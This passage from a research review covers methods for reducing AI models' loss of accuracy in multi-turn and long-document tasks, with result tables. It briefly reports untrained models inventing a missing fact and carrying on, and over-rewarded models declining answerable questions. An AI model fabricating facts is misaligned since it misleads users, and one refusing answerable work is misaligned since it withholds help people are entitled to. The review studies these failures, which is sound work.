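Reinforcement learning needs thousands of practice conversations, far more than Laban and Hayashi made, and their method takes one to four hours of manual checking per task. Luo and colleagues automate the work with a language model, which splits a grade-school problem from the GSM8K collection into its smallest logical parts, checks that nothing is missing or repeated, and takes out the question. The prompts need only one to three hand-made examples.

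The model in training never rereads the conversation. At each turn it sees the question, its current memory and one new piece, and it writes a new memory of at most 256 tokens. After the last piece, it answers from the question and the memory alone. The snowball problem might go like this (the memories are invented):

| Turn | New piece | Memory after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour | Makes 20 an hour. Target unknown. |
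| 2 | He wants 60 | Makes 20 an hour. Needs 60. |
| 3 | 2 melt every 15 minutes | Makes 20 an hour, loses 8, so gains 12. Needs 60. |

The model then divides 60 by 12 and answers five hours. If its second memory had been just "3 hours", it could not have allowed for the melting.

The reward depends only on the final answer, and every turn in the attempt receives the same reward. The model makes four attempts at each problem, and an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose three attempts succeed and one fails because of a bad second memory. The average is 0.75, so the successful attempts get +0.25 and the failed one gets −0.75. That penalty applies to all three memories and the answer, even though the first memory was fine. Over many problems, good memories appear more often in successful attempts, so training still reinforces them.

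Luo and colleagues trained two Qwen models only on GSM8K but also tested them on MATH-500. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent before and after training, using a memory in both cases.

| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.9 | 79.9 | 33.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 37.0 | 87.7 | 26.0 | 63.8 |

The scores before training are suspiciously low for grade-school mathematics. The 4B model could write only 1,024 tokens per response, which is very little for a thinking model. With a limit of 512, it scored 5.0 on MATH-500 before training. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish within the token limit.

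The skill also transferred to questions about long documents, which the 4B model read in 10 to 14 chunks. Its average F1 on five sets of questions rose from 41.7 to 54.9. Training that mixed irrelevant Wikipedia passages into the problems raised it to 59.6.

More surprisingly, even when Luo and colleagues gave the memory-trained models the full history instead of the memory, these models scored 15 to 36 points higher than models trained on full histories. The researchers suggest that having to compress the history teaches a model to pick out what matters. That is plausible, but they didn't test other explanations.

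The evidence covers only one model family and one training set. The setup is also easier than a real sharded conversation in one respect, because the question appears at every turn and the model isn't expected to answer until it has all the information. The results therefore show that models can learn to accumulate facts, but they don't test whether models can learn to hold off answering until they have enough information.

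### Rewarding a model for waiting

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, directly reward the model for waiting. In most practice conversations, the model earns a reward for a correct final answer. In 10% of them, the software withholds some pieces of the problem, and the model earns the reward only if it declines to answer. Training starts with whole problems, then moves on to problems split into two pieces. It adds another piece, up to a total of five, whenever the average reward reaches 80% of its early level on whole problems.

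After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 73.4% of unsolvable conversations, up from 33.5%. Its average score across the four pass/fail tasks with sharded instructions rose from 50.6 to 60.6. Training the same model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed its retention.

The share of training spent on abstaining strongly affects retention, as the results for Qwen3-1.7B show. Retention is the SHARDED score divided by the CONCAT score.

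| Practice that rewards abstaining | Retention | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

The model became better at the tasks when it got no reward for abstaining, but it also became even more likely to answer too early. It abstained when it should have answered if the reward for abstaining was too high.

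Ordinary reinforcement learning on complete problems has a similar side effect. In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found that it made Qwen2.5 models more likely to answer vague requests outright. But it also raised the 7B model's multi-turn mathematics score from 35.4 to 47.2, which the researchers attribute to better mathematical ability. They then removed one or two conditions from some practice problems and rewarded any reply that asked a question, hedged or declined. This raised the score to 55.4, so more than half of the 20-point gain came from ordinary training. The paper reports an improvement of about 75% over ordinary reinforcement learning, but that figure matches the gain over the original models. The gains over ordinary reinforcement learning were 17% and 26% for the two models.

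Waiting to answer does not help when the user starts with a complete request and later corrects it. The model should answer the first message, then stop relying on that answer after the correction.

### Looking past earlier replies

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, had GPT-4o diagnose failed conversations about problems that the models could usually solve when given everything in one message. GPT-4o traced 70% to 90% of the failures to earlier replies and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. Their training adds a bonus for final answers that the original model would probably have written if given the complete, correct instruction from the start.

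When users corrected themselves, training with the bonus raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 66.9 to 82.2, slightly below the 83.6 from ordinary reinforcement learning on the same conversations. The bonus helped more when mathematics problems arrived in pieces, raising the score from 63.8 to 85.7, compared with 80.3 for ordinary training.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, first measured how much earlier replies hurt by deleting all of them just before the final answer. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 60.2 to 78.0 on mathematics and from 16.8 to 54.5 on Actions. They then trained the model to behave more as if those replies weren't there:

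1. The model holds a normal sharded conversation, with its own replies in the context.
2. A slowly updated copy of the model reads only the user's messages and gives a probability for each token of a reply that the model wrote.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's.
4. For the final answer, the copy also sees the complete instruction.

This needs no program to check answers. Leaving out the training on middle turns lowered the average sharded score by 4.5 points, so what the model writes in those turns affects its score.

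Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, used a similar method but trained only the final answer, and only on mathematics conversations. The improvement carried over to five other kinds of task, where Qwen3-8B's average sharded score rose from 36.9 to 49.8. They also added a wrong solution to the context of a complete mathematics problem. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model's fell only to 89.3%.

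The next table compares scores for whole instructions with scores for instructions given in pieces. For the method of Li, Chen and colleagues, the whole-instruction scores use the CONCAT version.

| Source, model and tasks | Version | Whole | In pieces | Absolute drop | Retention | Errors grew by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, four tasks | Before | 80.9 | 50.6 | 30.3 | 63% | 2.6 |
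| | After | 81.4 | 60.6 | 20.7 | 75% | 2.1 |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Before | 78.2 | 44.3 | 33.9 | 57% | 2.6 |
| | After | 75.4 | 65.4 | 10.0 | 87% | 1.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, four tasks | Before | 79.3 | 52.8 | 26.5 | 67% | 2.3 |
| | After | 78.6 | 66.1 | 12.5 | 84% | 1.6 |
| Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Before | 90.2 | 65.9 | 24.3 | 73% | 3.5 |
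| | After | 90.2 | 82.5 | 7.7 | 91% | 1.8 |

All four methods reduced the degradation by every measure, with little change in scores on whole instructions. These results are much more consistent than those for thinking. They can't be used to rank the methods, though, because the tasks and simulated users differ. Zheng and colleagues also trained a separate set of added weights for each task, although one set trained on all four tasks did about as well.

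A model that learns to discount its own replies could lose information that exists nowhere else. In *tau2-bench*, where models handle simulated technical support with software tools, tool results appear only on the model's side of the conversation. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports that deleting that side cut success to 0% for every model tested. The trained models still see their replies, so they won't necessarily fail this way. In one narrow check, Lin and colleagues' model was equally accurate when the problem required something from an earlier reply. Nobody has yet shown the same for long tasks with tools.

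### Internal signs that a request is incomplete

If a model's internal state already signals that a fact is missing, training might only have to teach the model to act on that signal. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in 423 conversations of three to five turns. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal state just before each reply.

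Given one incomplete and one complete request, the probe correctly identified the incomplete one about 93% of the time. But a classifier that only counted the user's words reached 91%, and the two were about equal when the researchers compared requests at the same turn. The model therefore contains information about whether a request is complete, but there is no sign that this information goes beyond what the user's wording reveals.

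Next, whenever the probe classified a request as incomplete, the researchers' software told the model to ask a question, and a simulated user answered. In one problem, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter and sells the rest at $2 each. Qwen3.5-9B was prompted to ask about the tray size and the price, but the probe did not detect that the donation was still missing. The model answered $144 before the user mentioned the donation, then corrected its answer to $108.

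The table shows the percentage of conversations that succeeded. The perfect gate used the true labels, and the recap repeated all the user's messages before the final answer.

| Model | No gate | Probe gate | Perfect gate | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 83.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 59.8 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 82.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 50.6 | 58.4 | 66.0 | 63.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 81.1 | 85.3 | 86.1 | 85.6 |

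Qwen3.5-9B did worse with perfect information about when to ask than with no gate, and the recap beat the probe gate in all four models. Answering too early also did little harm here because the models usually revised their answers, whereas Laban and Hayashi found much lower scores after early attempts. Detecting when to ask more accurately would therefore help these models little unless training also taught them to use the answers they get. None of these studies trained a model on the internal signal.

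### More thinking or better timing?

Li, Chen and colleagues trained and tested their Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode, and the models improved without a reasoning trace. This is the clearest evidence against more thinking as the explanation for the improvement.

In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed one necessary fact from each of a set of grade-school problems. They trained a model by rewarding it first for reporting that information was missing, and then for solving the problem once it had the fact. They halved the first reward for each turn the model delayed, and penalized the model for requesting information when a problem was complete.

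| Model | Solved, before | Solved, after | Tokens, before | Tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.8% | 61.6% | 810 | 479 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.6% | 73.5% | 887 | 448 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.0% | 52.3% | 1,668 | 1,269 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.3% | 72.8% | 1,271 | 376 |

After training, all four models solved more problems and wrote less. The paper calls Qwen3-0.6B an exception, but its responses were longer only when compared with those from prompting or imitation training. The untrained models often wrote that they needed a missing number, then made one up and carried on. On one set of problems, 63% of their text came after the first sign of doubt, and much of it built on an invented fact. Training cut that share of the text to 27%.

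A prompt can produce part of this improvement without training. Telling Qwen3-1.7B that information might be missing raised its success rate to 66.7%, although the same prompt got Qwen2.5-1.5B only to 21.0%. The setting is also easy, because the simulated user always supplies the missing fact when the model detects that it is missing.

Thinking still has a role once the model has all the facts. Luo and colleagues' trained 4B model scored 63.8 on MATH-500 with a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, but only 51.6 with a limit of 512. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B, responses became 17% longer on mathematics and 6% shorter on code, and accuracy rose on both. None of these studies compares the same trained model with thinking on and off, so they don't show how much a reasoning trace would help a model that has already learned to wait for the facts before answering.

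## Are there better ways to spend the extra compute than a longer trace?

Other uses of the extra compute often work better than a longer trace, but the best choice depends on what is going wrong. On long documents, briefly training an open model on the input worked better than a long reasoning trace that used a similar estimated amount of compute. In conversation, moving a complete list of the requirements to a new chat recovers most of the lost performance and takes almost no extra compute. Voting among several answers helps less, and it does little if the model can't write out its reasoning.

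### Voting among several answers

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times and the software returns the most common answer. The attempts can run in parallel, and none adds to another's context.

Sinha and colleagues tested voting among repeated answers on the running-total task, with two new words per turn. Gemma 3 12B answered without written reasoning, and the researchers sampled enough answers at each turn to match the token use of one chain of thought. Voting raised accuracy only slightly, leaving it well below the accuracy of step-by-step reasoning.

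Voting can only choose among the answers a model already gives. Suppose the total is 88 and the user sends "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64). A model that writes out its working can note 57 and then subtract 64 to get −7. If it doesn't write out its working, it has to do both subtractions at once on every attempt, and sampling a hundred attempts doesn't give it the intermediate 57. If 30% of attempts give −7 and 40% give the same wrong number, extra votes only make the wrong number more likely to win.

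In theory, a model could learn to add a list of numbers in one go, because the additions can happen in parallel. So Sinha and colleagues also tested chains of 2-by-2 matrices, which computer scientists generally believe are harder to multiply in parallel. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but managed much longer chains with it.

Voting does better when each attempt includes some reasoning. Bansal and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 8,192 thinking tokens per question, either for one trace or split evenly among several. They tested it on LongBench-v2 and on ZeroScrolls, a set of long-document tasks that includes summarization as well as question answering.

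| Traces | Tokens per trace | LongBench-v2 | ZeroScrolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 33.5 | 23.9 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 36.6 | 28.2 |
| 16 | 512 | 31.7 | 24.7 |
| 32 | 256 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Eight short traces beat one long one by 3 to 4 points. With 32 traces, the LongBench-v2 score fell below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because many attempts never reached an answer. The best number of traces varies by task. On questions about a single document, 32 traces scored 51.8, compared with 42.0 for one trace, but on code 32 traces scored only 5.2.

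Voting is hard to apply to multi-turn degradation, even though Laban and Hayashi found that most of the loss comes from inconsistency between runs. Those runs diverge from the early turns, and a real user takes part in only one of them, so there are no others to vote across. Sampling only the last reply several times would give every attempt the same flawed history.

### Training on the input

Because of score dilution, a model may gain more from searching the input better than from writing more. Bansal and colleagues change the search with a method called query-only test-time training. As a model reads, each attention layer stores a key for every token, which determines how well the token matches a query, and a value, which is the content the token passes on. The method has four steps:

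1. The model reads the whole input once and stores the keys and values.
2. The software picks a random stretch of 128 tokens from the input and measures how well the model predicts each next token.
3. It slightly adjusts the weights that produce queries, in the direction that would improve those predictions. Everything else stays fixed.
4. After 32 rounds of steps 2 and 3, the adapted model answers the question.

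Adjusting all the weights would also change the keys and values, so the model would have to reprocess the input after each update. The researchers estimate that one such update on a 100,000-token input takes as much compute as generating 120,000 tokens.

To see why changing the query can help, suppose the training aimed directly at the target's attention weight. Leaving out a constant, one update would change the query q to

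q + η(k* − μ),

where k* is the target's key, μ is the average of all the keys weighted by attention, and η is the step size. The query moves toward the target and away from whatever currently gets the attention.

Say the target's key is (1, 0), nine distractors have the key (0, 1), and the query is (1, 1). A token's score is the dot product of query and key, so all ten tokens score 1 and the target gets 10% of the attention. The average key is (0.1, 0.9), and an update with η = 1 changes the query to (1.9, 0.1). The target now scores 1.9 and each distractor 0.1, which raises the target's share to 40%.

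In practice, the method trains on random stretches of text, without information about which token is the target. The mathematics therefore shows that better queries exist, but not that this training will find them. The evidence that it will comes from the bug-finding and transaction-log tests. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy in percent on inputs of 512 and about 10,000 tokens.

| Task | Method | Short input | Long input | Absolute drop | Retention | Errors grew by a factor of |
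|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code bug | Thinking | 50.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 20% | 1.8 |
| Code bug | Test-time training | 45.7 | 20.2 | 25.5 | 44% | 1.5 |
| Transaction log | Thinking | 36.0 | 1.0 | 35.0 | 3% | 1.5 |
| Transaction log | Test-time training | 28.0 | 8.4 | 19.6 | 30% | 1.3 |

Thinking did better on short inputs and worse on long ones. Test-time training reduced the degradation by all three measures, although 8.4% is still a very poor score. On the long inputs, the target received 35% of the attention in the code and 25% in the log with test-time training, compared with 12% and 4% with thinking.

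The method also did better on ordinary documents. The figures for the 32-billion-parameter model are again simple averages, and on ZeroScrolls they cover only five of the eight tasks.

| Model | LongBench-v2, no thinking | Thinking | Test-time training | ZeroScrolls, no thinking | Thinking | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.4 | 26.5 | 35.1 | 18.3 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
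| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 18.4 | 23.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 | 24.1 | 30.0 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.6 | 54.2 | 60.5 | 23.9 | 33.4 | 37.6 |

The paper's headline gains for Qwen3-4B, 12.6 and 14.1 points, are measured against the model without thinking. Compared with the model with thinking, the gains are 6.1 and 8.6 points. They come mostly from questions that depend on finding evidence. On QMSum, which asks for summaries of meetings, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 9.8 to 8.6 with either thinking or the paper's method.

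It is unclear how closely the two methods were matched on compute. By the researchers' rule of thumb, training uses as much compute as generating 2 × (number of updates) × (tokens per update) thinking tokens, which gives 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192. Their timing tests imply a much lower figure. For Qwen3-4B, the same training was equivalent to 1,365 thinking tokens on an 8,000-token input and 85 on a 128,000-token one. If those figures are right, thinking used far more compute than training in the main comparison and still performed worse.

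However, the team used held-out examples to choose the best of six learning rates for each data set. This tuning matters because the highest rate tried in a separate test cut accuracy on short transaction logs from 28.0% to 4.2%. The method also needs access to a model's weights, so customers of closed models can't use it unless the developer offers it.

### Dividing a budget between reading and thinking

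Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, study how reading cuts into the room for thinking in debates, where several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. With n copies and a window of W tokens, each copy has this much room to think:

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c,

where q is the length of the question, m the length of each message from another copy, and c a small overhead. The researchers then estimate the accuracy of one copy as

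p × g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ).

Here p is its accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the room at which accuracy reaches half of p, and κ sets how steeply accuracy rises around g₀.

For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics, p is 87.4%, g₀ is 256 tokens and κ is 6.9. With a 2,000-token window, a 128-token question, 320-token messages and 64 tokens of overhead, five copies have 528 tokens each and a predicted accuracy of about 87%. With a sixth copy, each has only 208 tokens and predicted accuracy falls to about 17%.

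Extra votes also help less than independent votes would, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, n votes are equivalent to n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent votes. In this example ρ is about 0.36, so five votes are equivalent to about two independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than three.

Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with plain voting, in which the copies never read each other's answers, in 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size. Voting did at least as well in 93% of them and significantly better in 57%, while debate did significantly better in 0.5%. On grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, voting's advantage shrank from 42 points with a 1,200-token window to less than a point with a 6,000-token window.

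Several attempts can also use tokens that a single trace leaves unused. When allowed up to 8,192 tokens on the grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-7B usually stopped after about 276 and scored 88.9%. A debating group scored 93.7%, and voting without debate gave the same improvement over the single trace.

These results may not carry over directly to reasoning models. The five models in the study have 3 to 12 billion parameters and typically need only a few hundred tokens per solution. A model that needs thousands of tokens would run short of room even in much larger windows. Debate messages also add no new facts about the problem, whereas a document or a user's requirements usually contain facts the model needs.

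### Restating the requirements

Rearranging the same facts in a conversation can make them much more useful. Laban and Hayashi tested a single recap at the end and a version in which the user repeats all earlier requirements at every turn. The table shows average scores on the four pass/fail tasks.

| Model | SHARDED | Repeated every turn | One recap at the end | Same list in a new chat (CONCAT) | FULL |
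|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 90.9 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 84.4 | 86.8 |

Laban and Hayashi report that repeating the requirements at every turn recovers 15% to 20% of the multi-turn loss, but the recovery calculated from their scores is 18% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. Repeating the requirements once, at the end, recovered 52% and 44%, but software can't easily do this because it doesn't know which message will be the user's last. Giving the model the requirements as a list in a new chat recovered about 94% and 93%.

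Unlike the recap, a new chat also removes the model's old replies. The 94% is a best case, though, because the researchers prepared and checked the list beforehand. In practice, the user or the model has to write the list at the end of a confused conversation, and a model may include its own assumptions. Even so, a user who notices that a chat has gone wrong will probably do better to start a new one with a complete request than to add another correction.

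### Continuing from a summary

Agents that work for hours often restart in a similar way, through a process called compaction. In the usual procedure, described in *CompactionRL* (2026), the model summarizes its history when the remaining space in its context window falls below a threshold. The software then builds a new context from the summary and the most recent turns, from which the model continues. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction has become the dominant approach for long-running agents, and many systems use it long before the window is full.

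Compaction can help a reasoning model by leaving more of its context window free for reasoning. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a report by the developers of a compaction system, tested a 27-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 programming tasks with a 49,000-token window. Compaction raised the share of long sessions in which the model solved the task from 41% to 53%, with the same total number of tokens. The gain could plausibly be from 2 to 23 percentage points. Without compaction, the model most often failed because it ran out of space in the middle of its reasoning, after its history had taken up most of the window.

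Shorter text by itself also seems to help some models. In the same paper, a 1.2-billion-parameter model correctly answered 17.6% of questions about past sessions when given the full 32,000-token history and 33.5% when given a version compacted to 16,000 tokens.

But a summary can lose something the task needs. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 tasks that agents had solved in all three trial runs before compaction. After compaction, accuracy averaged 56.7%, and the best model reached 68.5%. Some of that drop is probably due to selection, since a task can pass three trials by luck. But if the candidate tasks' success rates had been spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the ones that passed would succeed about 80% of the time on another try, which is clearly higher than the measured scores.

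A summary can also make a guess look like a fact, because after compaction the agent can't tell it from a real observation. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most call for decisions and next steps as well as facts. Much of the reasoning in the resulting summaries had no basis in what the agent had observed, and in most failed runs the agent followed a specific entry in the summary. The paper's remedy is to remove unsupported entries before the agent sees the summary. Another option is to train the model to write better summaries, as with the trained conversation memories.

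### Recursive calls

A recursive language model keeps most of a long input out of its context from the start. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the software stores the input as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to inspect parts of the input and can call another copy of itself on a short piece. Each call opens a separate context for one part of the problem and returns only its answer, so its intermediate work stays out of the caller's context (*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, 2026).

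Splitting the text into short pieces should reduce dilution. In the earlier example, 10,000 distractors limited the target to 1.5% of the attention. With 20 pieces of 500 distractors each, the limit rises to 23% in the piece that contains the target. The model still has to combine the answers from the pieces correctly, and on a task that needs every piece, an error on one can make the final answer wrong.

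Zhang and colleagues report that their method, used with GPT-5, outperformed compaction by a median of 26% on four long-input tasks, at comparable cost. It outperformed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by 13%. The method also handled inputs more than ten times as long as the model's context window. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to use the method did 28% better than the original model.

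Later work suggests that recursive calls are not the main source of the gains. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports that in a reproduction with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, the models overthought and made redundant calls, which greatly increased delays and token use. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compared recursion with a method in which the model still writes programs to examine the text, and revises them where it seems uncertain, but never calls itself. On inputs of at least 131,000 tokens, recursion performed only marginally better than this method. Most of the benefit may therefore come from using a program to select what the model reads, which needs far fewer calls.
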